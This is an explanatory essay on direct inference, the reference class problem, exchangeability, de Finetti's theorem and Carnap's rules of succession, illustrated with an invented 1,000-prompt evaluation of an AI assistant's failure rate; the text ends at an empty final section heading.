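# Direct inference from test frequencies to single cases, and the reference class problem

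## Inferring the next case from tested cases

Direct inference is the step from a known frequency in a class to a probability for one member of that class. In *Three Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn (2007) gives the example that if 2% of American males are doctors and Joe is an American male, then in appropriate circumstances one may conclude that the probability that Joe is a doctor is 0.02. Insurers reason this way when they price a policy, as do doctors when they quote a survival rate to a patient. Philosophers have long argued over which circumstances are appropriate. One difficulty is that Joe belongs to many classes, such as city dwellers and men over fifty, and the share of doctors differs between them. The class whose frequency is used is called the reference class, and the problem of choosing it is the reference class problem.

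A further difficulty is that a tester rarely knows the frequency in the whole class. She knows the results of the cases she tried, and she wants a probability for one she has not tried.

In an invented example, the 1,000-prompt test, evaluators draw 1,000 prompts at random from last month's use of a company's public AI assistant. They run the assistant on each prompt and mark every answer as a pass or a failure. The assistant fails on 10. The evaluators also note whether each prompt asked for help with code and whether the user wrote in English.

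| Kind of prompt | Prompts tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, coding | 195 | 8 | 4.1% |
| Non-English, coding | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| English, non-coding | 705 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Non-English, non-coding | 95 | 1 | 1.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |

The next prompt is a coding question in Portuguese from a user who wants help finding a bug. How likely is the assistant to fail?

The obvious answer is 1%, the overall failure rate. But the assistant failed on 4% of the coding prompts (8 of 200) and 1% of the prompts not in English (1 of 100). Only five prompts were in both groups. The assistant passed all five, but an assistant that failed on one such prompt in ten would still do so about 59% of the time.

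### Direct, predictive and inverse inference

Inductive reasoning is reasoning whose conclusion goes beyond its premises. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap sorted it by the kind of premises it starts from and the kind of conclusion it reaches.

*Direct inference* is inference from a whole population to a sample taken from it. Suppose the company had run the assistant on all 400,000 of last month's prompts and found 4,800 failures. If someone picks one of those prompts without revealing which, the probability that the assistant failed on it is 4,800/400,000, or 1.2%. Carnap showed that, for a sample of one, the probability always equals the frequency in the population. He pointed out that this holds however one initially assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, as long as one treats all individuals alike. For that reason, he thought direct inference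 was closer to deduction than the other kinds of inductive inference are.

*Predictive inference* is inference from one sample to another that does not overlap with it. Carnap called this the most important inductive inference, and its most important special case is the one where the second sample is a single individual. The observed frequency can't simply be used as the probability for that individual. If three out of three individuals have a property, doing so gives the fourth a probability of 1 of having it, which Carnap found hardly acceptable. After five passes, the same method would assign zero risk to the Portuguese coding question.

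*Inverse inference* goes from a sample to the population it came from. Carnap judged it far more useful in practical statistics than direct inference, because statisticians usually have figures only for samples. He also listed inference by analogy, which goes from the traits of one individual to those of another that resembles it. The last kind on his list, universal inference, goes from a sample to a law without exceptions, such as "the assistant never fails on a prompt about cooking".

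In these terms, going from a test score to the next case is predictive inference. One can also make the journey in two stages, with an inverse inference from the 1,000 prompts to the failure rate among untested prompts, and then a direct inference from that rate to the next prompt. The two routes agree. Write *r* for a possible failure rate among the untested prompts, with the next prompt among them. If nothing else about the next prompt bears on the matter, then

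P(next prompt fails | test results) = Σ *r* × P(rate is *r* | test results),

where the sum runs over all the values *r* might have. The probabilities on the right are the product of the inverse inference. The factor *r* is the direct inference: given that rate, the probability for one prompt is *r*. Someone who came away from the test 70% confident that the rate is 1%, and 30% confident that it is 2%, should put the next failure at 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2%, or 1.3%.

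The two stages of the inference are worth separating because they go wrong for different reasons. The rate in a sample may differ from the rate in its population, but testing a million prompts would nearly remove that risk. The population's rate may also be the wrong one to use for a particular case, such as a coding question in Portuguese, and a larger sample would not fix that.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the inverse stage in machine learning the generalization inference. It goes from the *empirical error*, the average error over the test cases (here 10/1,000), to the *expected error*, the system's average error over new cases drawn from the same source. Because the expected error is still an average, a statement about one new case also requires the direct step. Evaluators do not always make the inference to the population. NIST's *New Report*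 (2026), from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that common ways of reporting results can conflate different notions of performance. Estimates of the wider accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Carnap's direct inference reaches a conclusion about a sample of any size, while Thorn's reaches one about a single member. *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2021) likewise treats it as a way to get probabilities for single cases from general statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Induction* records quite different uses. David Stove described inverse inference as going from frequency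 to probability, and direct inference as the converse. Read literally, his description makes the step from 2% of men to Joe an inverse inference. Donald Williams kept "inverse" for working out the probability of *p* given *q* from the probability of *q* given *p*, as in Bayes' theorem. The useful sense of direct inference for a tester is the narrow one, from a known frequency to one member of the class.

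### Frequency, chance and degree of belief

"The probability of failure is 1%" can mean at least three things. It can refer to a frequency, meaning that 1% of some class of prompts fail. It can refer to a physical chance, the tendency of a particular set-up to produce a failure. Or it can refer to a degree of belief, how confident a person with certain evidence ought to be that a failure will occur.

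Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, grouped the first two together as statistical probability. This is often the actual frequency of something within a reference class, but it may also be a potential frequency. A physicist who examines a new die and finds it a perfect, uniform cube can say that the probability of an ace is 1/6, even if the die is destroyed before anyone throws it. The claim describes a disposition of the die, like the elasticity of a spring. Inductive probability belongs to a hypothesis in relation to a body of evidence. Carnap illustrated this with three observers of one die. The first knows only that it is a cube, and the second also knows that it is heavily loaded, but not towards which face. For both, the inductive probability of an ace is 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace, so for that observer the probability is higher. Since the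 die is the same in each case, these probabilities cannot all be properties of the die.

*Probability and Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the contrast between degree of belief and physical chance with an example from Patrick Maher. A coin has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. Asked for the probability of heads, you could sensibly answer "one half" as a degree of belief, or "either 0 or 1, but I don't know which" as a physical chance.

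Both answers have a counterpart in the 1,000-prompt test. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. That prompt then has a physical chance of failure. An overall failure rate of 1% is equally compatible with a 1% chance on every prompt and with an assistant that always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Real evaluations show differences of this sort. In NIST's analysis, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about the validity of arguments. On the table questions, the models performed more consistently across attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. The average was therefore a poorer guide to the result on any one table question than on any one argument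 question.

The evaluators' conclusion about the next prompt is a degree of belief, reasonable given the test results and whatever else they know. A colleague who knows more about the Portuguese prompt may therefore hold a different degree of belief without either of them having made a mistake. The conclusion could be a frequency only in the trivial sense that a single event happens either every time or not at all. To conclude that the next prompt has a particular physical chance, the evaluators would also need to know that all prompts in the class share the same chance, or have some other way of finding the chance for this one. A table of passes and failures does not provide that information.

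### The statistical syllogism

Philosophers often write the step from class to individual as an argument, the *statistical syllogism*:

- A proportion *x* of Fs are G.
- *a* is an F.
- Therefore, the probability that *a* is G is *x*.

In a bolder version, for cases where *x* is close to 1, the conclusion is simply that *a* is G. Some authors treat "statistical syllogism" and "direct inference" as synonyms. Pollock (1992) distinguished them in *The theory of nomic probability*, where he derived a theory of direct inference from a precise version of the syllogism and a strengthened probability calculus.

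An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The bolder version fails this test. If 99% of prompts pass and the next item is a prompt, it may still be one of the failures. Even a perfect record would not make the inference valid, as David Hume saw in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains his point: even if every F examined so far has been G, the next F may not be.

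The version that ends in a probability is also invalid, though this is harder to detect because no single result can contradict it. Suppose that the table's failure rates for coding prompts and non-English prompts hold exactly in the whole population, and that the next prompt is a coding prompt that is not in English. Since 4% of coding prompts fail, the inference gives this prompt a 4% probability of failure. Since 1% of non-English prompts fail, it also gives the same prompt a 1% probability. The premises are all true, but one person with one body of evidence cannot consistently hold both conclusions. The form of argument is therefore invalid, because a valid one never leads from truths to a contradiction. Suppes, in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, gives the example of a man called Jones, whose probability of living another fifteen years may differ depending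 on whether he is classed as a man between fifty and sixty or as a member of a class that begins at fifty-five.

Weakening the conclusion from "it will" to "it probably will" does not close the gap between the tested cases and the next one. Hume made this point, on the ground that experience no more reveals a probable connection than a necessary one. An added premise can close the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a theorem that, in a finite population, if one's probabilities stay the same however one swaps the individuals around, then the probability that any individual has a trait equals the trait's frequency in the population. Given that premise, the inference follows mathematically, and the only remaining question is whether the premise holds for the case at hand. For the next prompt, the premise is open to dispute because the evaluators know which language the prompt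 is in and what it asks for.

### What the inference has to assume

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are jointly sufficient for the generalization inference. The test data must be independent of the model, which they are not if, for example, developers trained the model on the test. The cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, though they often widen the margin of error. Sample size is the easiest condition to check. For example, with 10 failures in 1,000 random draws, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

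Drawing a conclusion about the Portuguese coding question also requires assumptions that no interval accounts for. One is that swapping the tested cases and the new case would not change the probabilities, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability and Carnap called symmetry. The cases can meet this condition even if their content differs. The random draw partly supports the assumption for last month's prompts, but the next prompt was never in that pool. If the company updated the assistant this morning, the test was also run on a different system.

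The inference also assumes that the frequency comes from the right class. A coding prompt belongs both to "all prompts", where the frequency is 1%, and to "coding prompts", where it is 4%. The arithmetic doesn't determine which frequency to use.

Finally, the inference assumes neutral selection, meaning that the way cases were chosen did not depend on whether they would fail. This holds for the 1,000 tested prompts because the evaluators drew them by lottery, but a user sends the next prompt for his own reasons. If he turns to the assistant only after another tool has failed, his prompts will be harder than the tested ones.

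## Exchangeability, the symmetry assumption

Exchangeability is the premise from which direct inference follows mathematically. Write X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ for the results of *n* cases, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives the standard definition. The probabilities P are exchangeable if

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = y₁, …, Xₙ = yₙ)

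whenever the list y₁, …, yₙ is a rearrangement of the list x₁, …, xₙ. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite opening stretch of it is. With three prompts, fail-pass-pass, pass-fail-pass and pass-pass-fail must all have the same probability. In the 1,000-prompt test there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place 10 failures among 1,000 positions, and under exchangeability they are all equally probable. Only the number of failures matters.

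Under exchangeability, a label such as "case 17" provides no information about the result. Zabell (1984) justifies this in *W.E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* on the grounds that the numbers only identify the cases.

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced the idea in 1924, in an appendix to his *Logic*, and called it the permutation postulate. Few people noticed, even though his students included John Maynard Keynes and Frank Ramsey. The philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the book and, as Zabell recounts, thought the appendix very good mathematics and very bad probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), built a theory of prediction on the same condition. Carnap reached it in the 1940s through formal logic, and reproduced much of Johnson's work without knowing it.

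### Three cases and one property

For three prompts and one property, failure, there are eight of what Carnap called *state descriptions*, each of which specifies which prompts the assistant fails on. There are four *structure descriptions*, each of which specifies only how many prompts the assistant fails on. Carnap's inductive logic starts from a measure function *m*, which gives the state descriptions weights that add up to 1. The probability of any statement is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true. A measure function is symmetric if it gives the same weight to state descriptions with the same number of failures.

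The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two symmetric functions, *m*† and *m*\*. Under *m*†, all eight state descriptions have equal weight. Under *m*\*, each of the four structure descriptions has a weight of 1/4, split equally among the state descriptions it contains. In the table, F stands for a failure and P for a pass.

| Failures | State descriptions | Weight of each under *m*† | Weight of each under *m*\* |
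|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PPP | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | FPP, PFP, PPF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | FFP, FPF, PFF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | FFF | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Both functions give the first prompt a 1/2 probability of failure, but they differ in the probabilities they give later prompts once earlier results are known. Suppose the assistant fails on the first prompt. Under *m*\*, the state descriptions that begin with F have a total weight of 1/2, and those that begin with FF have a total weight of 1/12 + 1/4, or 1/3. The probability that the second prompt also fails is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3. After two failures, the probability of failure on the third prompt is 3/4. After one failure and one pass, it is 1/2 again.

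Under *m*†, the results are independent of each other, so the probability for the next prompt stays at 1/2 even after two failures, or two thousand in a longer sequence. Carnap took this as a strong argument against using *m*† for induction.

Since both functions are symmetric, exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from experience. But with it you only have to decide how probable each number of failures is, from 0 to *N*, instead of assigning weights to all 2ᴺ state descriptions of *N* cases. Carnap's later rules for predicting the next case, which use a number λ, are one family of methods for choosing these probabilities.

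### From symmetry to direct inference

Suppose an evaluator knows that *N* exchangeable cases contain exactly *R* failures, but has no information about which ones they are. By the theorem stated earlier, each case then has probability *R*/*N* of failure.

1. Shuffling the cases never changes the number of failures. If her probabilities were exchangeable before she learned the total, they are still exchangeable afterwards.
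2. Exchangeable cases all have the same probability of failure, because swapping any two of them makes no difference. Call this probability *p*.
3. The expected number of failures is the sum of the probabilities for the individual cases, which is *Np*. This is true even if the results depend on each other.
4. She knows that the number of failures is *R*. So *Np* = *R*, and *p* = *R*/*N*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the proportional syllogism. With 4,800 failures among last month's 400,000 prompts, it gives an unidentified prompt from that month a 1.2% probability of being a failure. The proof uses only the total and the symmetry, so it requires neither physical chances nor a random draw of the prompt.

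The second step is the vulnerable one. Suppose the evaluator learns that the prompt in question asks for help with code, and she believes that coding prompts fail more often than others. Swapping it with a request for a recipe would now change her probabilities, so the cases no longer share a single *p*. Her probabilities for the 400,000 prompts must still add up to 4,800, so they must average 1.2%. But she could assign 4% to some prompts and almost nothing to others, and the total doesn't determine which prompts get which.

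### When more failures lower the risk

The theorem has a consequence that surprises many people. An evaluator has an archive of 10,000 answers and knows that exactly 100 are wrong, but not which ones. She checks 1,000 and finds 19 wrong, nearly twice the 10 she expected. What is the probability that the next answer is wrong?

The probability has gone down from 1% to 0.9%. The 9,000 unchecked answers contain the other 81 wrong ones and are still exchangeable with each other, so the theorem applies to them, and each has a probability of 81/9,000 of being wrong. If she had found only one wrong answer, the probability would have risen to 99/9,000, or 1.1%. Zabell gives the general rule for draws without replacement. If *R* of *N* cases are failures, and the first *n* draws have turned up *r* of them, the probability that the next draw is a failure is (*R* − *r*)/(*N* − *n*). Card players use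 the same rule when they reason that every ace on the table makes another ace less likely.

Testers normally see the opposite, because they don't know the total. Suppose the evaluator thinks the archive is equally likely to contain 100 or 200 wrong answers. Before she checks anything, her probability that any given answer is wrong is 1.5%. Then she finds 19 wrong answers in 1,000. That result is much more likely if the archive contains 200 wrong answers than if it contains 100, so her confidence in 200 rises from 50% to about 97%. Her probability that the next answer is wrong rises to about 2.0%.

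A failure in the sample leaves one fewer in the remainder, but it is also evidence that there were more failures to begin with. If she knows the total number of failures, only the first effect operates; otherwise the second usually dominates, and an observed failure makes another failure more likely. Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, makes this direction an explicit condition, requiring that each newly observed patient with a disease make it more attractive to bet that the next patient has it too. He points out that sampling without replacement violates the condition, even though Carnap's mathematics still works there with minor changes.

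The archive also shows that exchangeable cases need not be independent. The probability that the first answer is wrong is 100/10,000. If it is wrong, the probability that the second is also wrong drops to 99/9,999. But wrong-then-right and right-then-wrong are still equally probable, each with probability (100 × 9,900)/(10,000 × 9,999).

### De Finetti's theorem

Most of the time, a tester's cases have no known total and no obvious last member. De Finetti found out what exchangeability amounts to in that situation. If an infinite sequence of passes and failures is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of *n* results with *h* failures has the probability

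∫₀¹ *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(*p*).

The expression *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability of the sequence if each case fails independently with the same chance *p*. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of *p*, weighted by μ. Conversely, every such mixture is exchangeable.

So a person who treats the cases as exchangeable reasons exactly as if there were a constant but unknown failure rate, with μ as her uncertainty about it. She doesn't have to believe in a physical chance of failure, because the unknown rate follows mathematically from her judgement that order doesn't matter. One can also read *p* as a long-run frequency, because, as Zabell notes, exchangeability implies that the share of failures almost surely converges to a limit.

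The mixture makes it possible to learn from earlier results. Suppose the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The probability that the first prompt fails is then 3%. If it fails, the 5% rate becomes five times as likely as the 1% rate, and the probability that the second prompt fails rises to about 4.3%. The results depend on each other only because the rate is unknown, so someone who already knew the rate would learn nothing about the second prompt from the first.

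This also explains the difference between Carnap's two functions. You get *m*† if μ puts all its weight on *p* = 1/2. A person who is certain of the rate has nothing left to learn about it, so two thousand failures wouldn't change her mind. You get *m*\* if μ spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1. Thomas Bayes had used the same even spread in the eighteenth century. According to Zabell, he justified it by arguing that someone who knows nothing about an event should consider every possible number of occurrences equally likely.

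The theorem requires a sequence that could go on forever. Konstantopoulos, in *Finite and Infinite Exchangeability*, gives a simple example of how it fails for a finite sequence. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, and you draw both. Red-blue and blue-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But they are not a mixture of independent draws. In such a mixture, red-red could have probability zero only if the chance of red were certain to be zero, and then red would never come up. The sequence also can't be extended to a third exchangeable draw, because every pair of draws would have to differ in colour, and among three draws of two colours at least two must match.

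The theorem is nearly true for long finite sequences. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) considered the first *k* cases of an exchangeable sequence of length *n*, where each case has one of *c* possible results. They proved that the variation distance between the probabilities for these *k* cases and the nearest mixture of independent draws is at most 2*ck*/*n*. Variation distance measures how far two sets of probabilities can differ on any event. With passes and failures, *c* is 2. For 1,000 prompts out of an exchangeable 400,000, the bound is 0.01, so an evaluator can safely think in terms of an unknown constant rate. For 1,000 answers out of 10,000, it is 0.4, which gives little reassurance. If there are infinitely many possible results, as with a score on a continuous scale, the bound becomes *k*(*k* − 1)/*n*. For 1,000 cases out of 400,000, this is about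 2.5, which is too large to rule anything out. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that the rates *k*/*n* and *k*(*k* − 1)/*n* cannot be improved.

### Weather, updates and partial exchangeability

Draws without replacement are exchangeable, but daily weather usually isn't. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, and the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry. The sequence wet-wet-dry-dry then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 6.4%. Wet-dry-wet-dry has the same number of wet days, but its probability is only 0.4%. A forecaster who treated the days as exchangeable would count 50 wet days in the last 100 and put tomorrow's chance of rain at about 50%. If it is raining today, the right figure is 80%. The answers in a long conversation with an AI assistant may not be exchangeable either, if a mistake in one makes a mistake in the next more likely.

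Suppose the company updated the assistant halfway through the 1,000-prompt test, and 9 of the 10 failures came before the update. The new version will answer the next prompt, and it failed on only 1 of its 500 prompts. Evaluators who assumed exchangeability would ignore when the failures occurred and base their prediction for the next prompt on 10 failures in 1,000.

Exchangeability would fail even if the evaluators had no idea whether the update made the assistant better or worse, because they could still expect failures to cluster in one version. Suppose each version has a failure rate of either 1% or 5%, with equal probability and independently of the other. Two given prompts sent to the same version both fail with probability 0.13% (half of 1% squared plus half of 5% squared). Two given prompts sent to different versions both fail with probability 0.09% (the average failure rate, 3%,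 squared). Exchangeability requires these two probabilities to be equal.

De Finetti's repair was *partial exchangeability*. You sort the cases into types and require only that reordering cases *within* a type leaves the probabilities unchanged. Huttegger's examples are flips of two different coins and a medical trial with men and women. A version of the representation theorem still holds, except that each type now has an unknown rate of its own. If the old version fails on *h* of *n* prompts and the new one on *j* of *k*, the probability of any particular sequence of results is

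∫∫ *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ *q*ʲ(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ʲ dμ(*p*, *q*),

where *p* is the rate of the old version and *q* the rate of the new one.

The distribution μ now covers both rates together, and it determines how much evidence one version's results provide about the other. Suppose again that both rates are either 1% or 5%, and that extensive testing has shown the old version's rate to be 5%. If the evaluators consider the rates independent, their probability that the new version fails stays at 3%. If they are certain that the update left the rate unchanged, the probability is 5%, and full exchangeability holds again. If they think there is an 80% chance that the rate stayed the same, and that otherwise it switched to the other value, the probability is 4.2%. De Finetti regarded this as a kind of reasoning by analogy. As Huttegger points out, the influence of one type on another doesn't last very long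 in this scheme, and once the new version has a long record of its own, the probability depends mainly on that record.

Evaluators can make the same repair in the 1,000-prompt test. If they doubt that coding prompts are exchangeable with recipes, they can treat each of the four kinds of prompt separately. The Portuguese coding question then belongs to a type with five tested cases and no failures, and the prediction for it depends almost entirely on how relevant the evaluators think the 195 English coding prompts are, which the data do little to settle. If they sort the prompts ever more finely, each prompt eventually becomes its own type, and the prediction depends entirely on μ.

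Sorting days into types doesn't make them exchangeable in a weather record, because their order matters. *Markov exchangeability* accounts for order by requiring equal probabilities only for sequences that start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as wet to dry. Diaconis and Freedman extended de Finetti's result to such sequences in *De Finetti's theorem for Markov chains* (1980).

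### What kind of assumption is it?

Philosophers disagree about what justifies assuming exchangeability. On Huttegger's reading, Carnap treated it in his early work as a requirement of rationality. This is close to the principle of indifference, by which you give possibilities equal probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. If you have no evidence about the order of the results, it would be arbitrary, and so irrational, to consider fail-pass more likely than pass-fail. If this is right, someone without such evidence who refuses to give an unidentified prompt from last month a 1.2% probability of failure is making a logical mistake.

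But exchangeability is a much stronger commitment than ignorance about order. Suppose that the results alternate between pass and fail for 1,000 cases. Someone who uses *m*\* will still put the probability of failure on the next case at 1/2, because she considers only that 500 of the 1,000 failed. She will never learn the pattern, however long it continues. Someone who knew nothing about the order would presumably want to be able to learn it.

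Carnap's defenders have a reasonable answer to the example of the updated assistant. Before any evidence comes in, they can apply the symmetry to prompts together with all their properties, including which version answered them. Evidence about the versions can then break the symmetry between results without violating the original requirement. Huttegger discusses a system of this sort by Patrick Maher, in which the exchangeable items are pairs of traits, such as how a coin lands and which hand flipped it. This doesn't help with alternation or the weather, though. "The day after a wet day" describes a relation between two days, and shuffling the days destroys it.

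Scholars also dispute whether Carnap held the view at all. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, argues that Carnap's programme was committed to tolerance, meaning that choosing a system of inductive logic is a practical matter, not a philosophical one. On this reading, Carnap's systems were tools for stating inductive assumptions precisely, and he never set out to find the true axioms. Groves knows that critics have objected to exchangeability because of its link to the principle of indifference, but he does not think the objection shows that the programme is unviable. However, if the choice is merely practical, we can't conclude from it that someone who chooses differently is irrational.

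For de Finetti, exchangeability was a personal judgement about the situation one is in. The judgement rests on knowledge, for instance that nobody changed the assistant during the test, and not on a lack of it. Being rational then means being consistent. If you judge the cases to be exchangeable, your predictions have to fit that judgement, and if you use the predictions, you can't deny the judgement behind them. Wakker shows how this judgement would appear in betting. Someone who holds it would pay as much for a ticket that wins if the next patient has disease A and the one after has disease B as for a ticket on B followed by A.

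This view may permit too much. A developer who dislikes the test results could declare that the tested prompts are nothing like the ones users will send, and de Finetti could not call him irrational for that alone. But de Finetti could require him to be consistent. If the developer dismisses the 10 failures as evidence about use for this reason, he must dismiss the 990 passes too. He also cannot set the failed prompts apart after seeing the results, unless his probabilities before the test already treated them differently.

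Consistency of this kind won't satisfy people who have to rely on someone else's test. They will want to treat exchangeability as a substantive claim about how the results came about, and to see evidence for it. The results can be checked for this. If all 1,000 were exchangeable, 10 failures would split 9 to 1 or more unevenly between the two halves of the test only about 2% of the time, so a split of 9 before the update and 1 after it is a reason to doubt that they are. Zabell similarly writes that exchangeability may or may not be an adequate description of our state of knowledge. Johnson had said much the same about his later postulate that the prediction for an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and on the number of trials. He thought it was the logician's job to say under what factual conditions such a postulate is useful.

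De Finetti's followers can reply that exchangeability is a property of an evaluator's probabilities, not of the results themselves. An evaluator who has heard about the update and one who hasn't may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same 1,000 results. This seems right, but a personal judgement still needs evidence, because it can be well or badly informed. The more serious limitation is that the 9-to-1 calculation only compares tested cases with each other, so even an even split would not show that the next prompt belongs with them.

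## Carnap's rules for the next case

Someone who treats the tested cases as exchangeable counts the failures and ignores their order. She still needs a rule for turning the count into a probability. Carnap's rule is that, after *k* failures in *n* cases,

P(next case fails) = (*k* + λγ)/(*n* + λ).

Here γ (gamma) is the probability of failure before any testing, and λ (lambda) is the number of observations that this prior probability counts as. With λ = 10 and γ = 5%, an evaluator reasons as if she had already seen ten cases containing half a failure. The probability that the next case fails is a weighted average of γ and the observed frequency *k*/*n*. After ten real cases the two have equal weight, and after 1,000 the prior probability has about 1% of the weight.

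Wakker interprets λ as the size of a hypothetical sample. In his medical example, λ should be larger if the prior evidence is more reliable, and smaller if the earlier patients closely resemble the new patient needing treatment.

### Where the rule comes from

Many other formulas also start at γ and move towards the observed frequency. The argument for this one starts from exchangeability and adds a postulate that W. E. Johnson proposed in an article published posthumously in 1932. The statistician I. J. Good later named it the *sufficientness postulate*. It requires the probability of an outcome on the next case to depend only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of cases observed, not on how the remaining cases divide among the other outcomes.

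Johnson sketched his proof, and Zabell filled in the gaps. The proof assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes and that every sequence of outcomes has positive probability. Suppose evaluators mark each answer as a pass, a minor error or a serious error, and 100 answers contain 90 passes, 3 minor errors and 7 serious ones.

1. Imagine that one of the passes had been a minor error instead. By the postulate, the probability that the next answer is a serious error stays the same. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, whatever minor errors gain by going from 3 to 4, passes lose by going from 90 to 89. If that pass had been a serious error instead, serious errors would have gained this same amount by going from 7 to 8. They would also have gained it if the extra serious error had replaced a minor one, and then minor errors would have lost it by going from 3 to 2. So the step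 from 2 to 3 minor errors is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The same reasoning works for any counts and any outcome, so each extra occurrence adds a fixed amount *b*. The probability of outcome *i* after *nᵢ* occurrences is therefore *aᵢ* + *bnᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is a constant.

2. The probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. If *A* is the sum of the *aᵢ*, then *A* + *bn* = 1. If *b* is zero, nobody learns anything from the results. Otherwise, divide everything by *b* and write *cᵢ* for *aᵢ*/*b* and *C* for the sum of the *cᵢ*. The probability of outcome *i* becomes (*nᵢ* + *cᵢ*)/(*n* + *C*).

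3. So far, the *cᵢ* could be different for each sample size. Exchangeability prevents this. It requires "minor error, then serious error" to be as probable on the next two cases as "serious error, then minor error". Each of these is a product of two probabilities, one for sample size *n* and one for *n* + 1. Setting the products equal for a record that contains only minor errors, doing the same for a record that contains only serious errors, and subtracting one equation from the other shows that *c*(minor) + *c*(serious) is the same at both sample sizes. This holds for every pair of outcomes. With three outcomes, the sums of the pairs determine each *cᵢ*, so each *cᵢ* is constant.

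Writing λ for *C* and γ for *cᵢ*/*C* gives Carnap's rule.

With only two outcomes, the first step fails. Whatever probability one gives to failure, a pass gets the rest, so the sufficientness postulate is automatically true and rules nothing out. For a pass-or-fail test, one has to assume directly that each additional failure in a sample of a given size raises the probability of failure on the next case by the same amount. Not every exchangeable sequence meets this assumption. For example, if an assistant's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the probability that it fails on a third prompt is 2.9% after no failures on the first two, 4.3% after one and 4.8% after two, so the first failure raises the probability more than the second does.

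The rule also covers the archive of 10,000 answers with exactly 100 wrong ones, if λ can be negative. With λ = −10,000 and γ = 1%, after 19 wrong answers in the first 1,000, the rule gives (19 − 100)/(1,000 − 10,000), or 0.9%, the same figure as before. Zabell shows that λ must be positive if the exchangeable sequence could go on forever.

Carnap at first assumed both the postulate and the formula. His collaborator John Kemeny then showed that the formula follows from the postulate when there are more than two outcomes. In *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, Fortini and Petrone describe statisticians' renewed interest in this style of reasoning, with methods that start from rules for prediction and may bypass models of unknown quantities.

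### From Laplace to Carnap

Several well-known rules differ only in their values of λ and γ.

| Rule | λ | γ | Probability of failure after *k* failures in *n* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 0 | none needed | *k*/*n* |
| Jeffreys's prior | 1 | 1/2 | (*k* + 1/2)/(*n* + 1) |
| Laplace's rule of succession | 2 | 1/2 | (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) |
| Carnap's c\* with κ kinds of case, *w* of them failures | κ | *w*/κ | (*k* + *w*)/(*n* + κ) |
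| No learning | infinite | any | γ |

Carnap found the straight rule, where λ is 0, hardly acceptable because it gives zero risk after five passes. At the other extreme, where λ is infinite, evidence never changes the prior probability. The function *m*†, which gives every state description equal weight, leads to this second rule with γ = 1/2.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the rule of succession in the eighteenth century by assuming that all failure rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. His most famous example was the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, the odds that it will rise tomorrow are 1,826,214 to 1. Laplace meant this calculation only for a person who knows nothing except the count, though critics have ridiculed it ever since. As Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession*, Laplace added at once that the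 odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

Laplace's assumption suits an endless sequence of cases. In 1799 two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, solved the same problem for an urn with a finite number of balls, each drawn once, where every possible composition of the urn is equally likely. They got Laplace's answer, whatever the size of the urn. Evaluators who draw 1,000 prompts from a pool of 400,000 can therefore use the same rule as those who draw from an endless stream.

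Carnap's rule c\* comes from the function *m*\*, which gives equal weight to each structure description. If the language contains only one property, such as failure, there are two kinds of case and c\* is Laplace's rule. Three yes-or-no properties (failure, coding and English) produce eight kinds of case, four of which are kinds of failure. Carnap called the number of kinds a property covers its *logical width*, *w*, so here the width of failure is four. In his 1952 book he replaced this single rule with the *λ-continuum*, a range of rules with one for each value of λ. His last work on the subject also allowed prior probabilities that do not come from counting kinds.

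### The rule applied to the 1,000-prompt test

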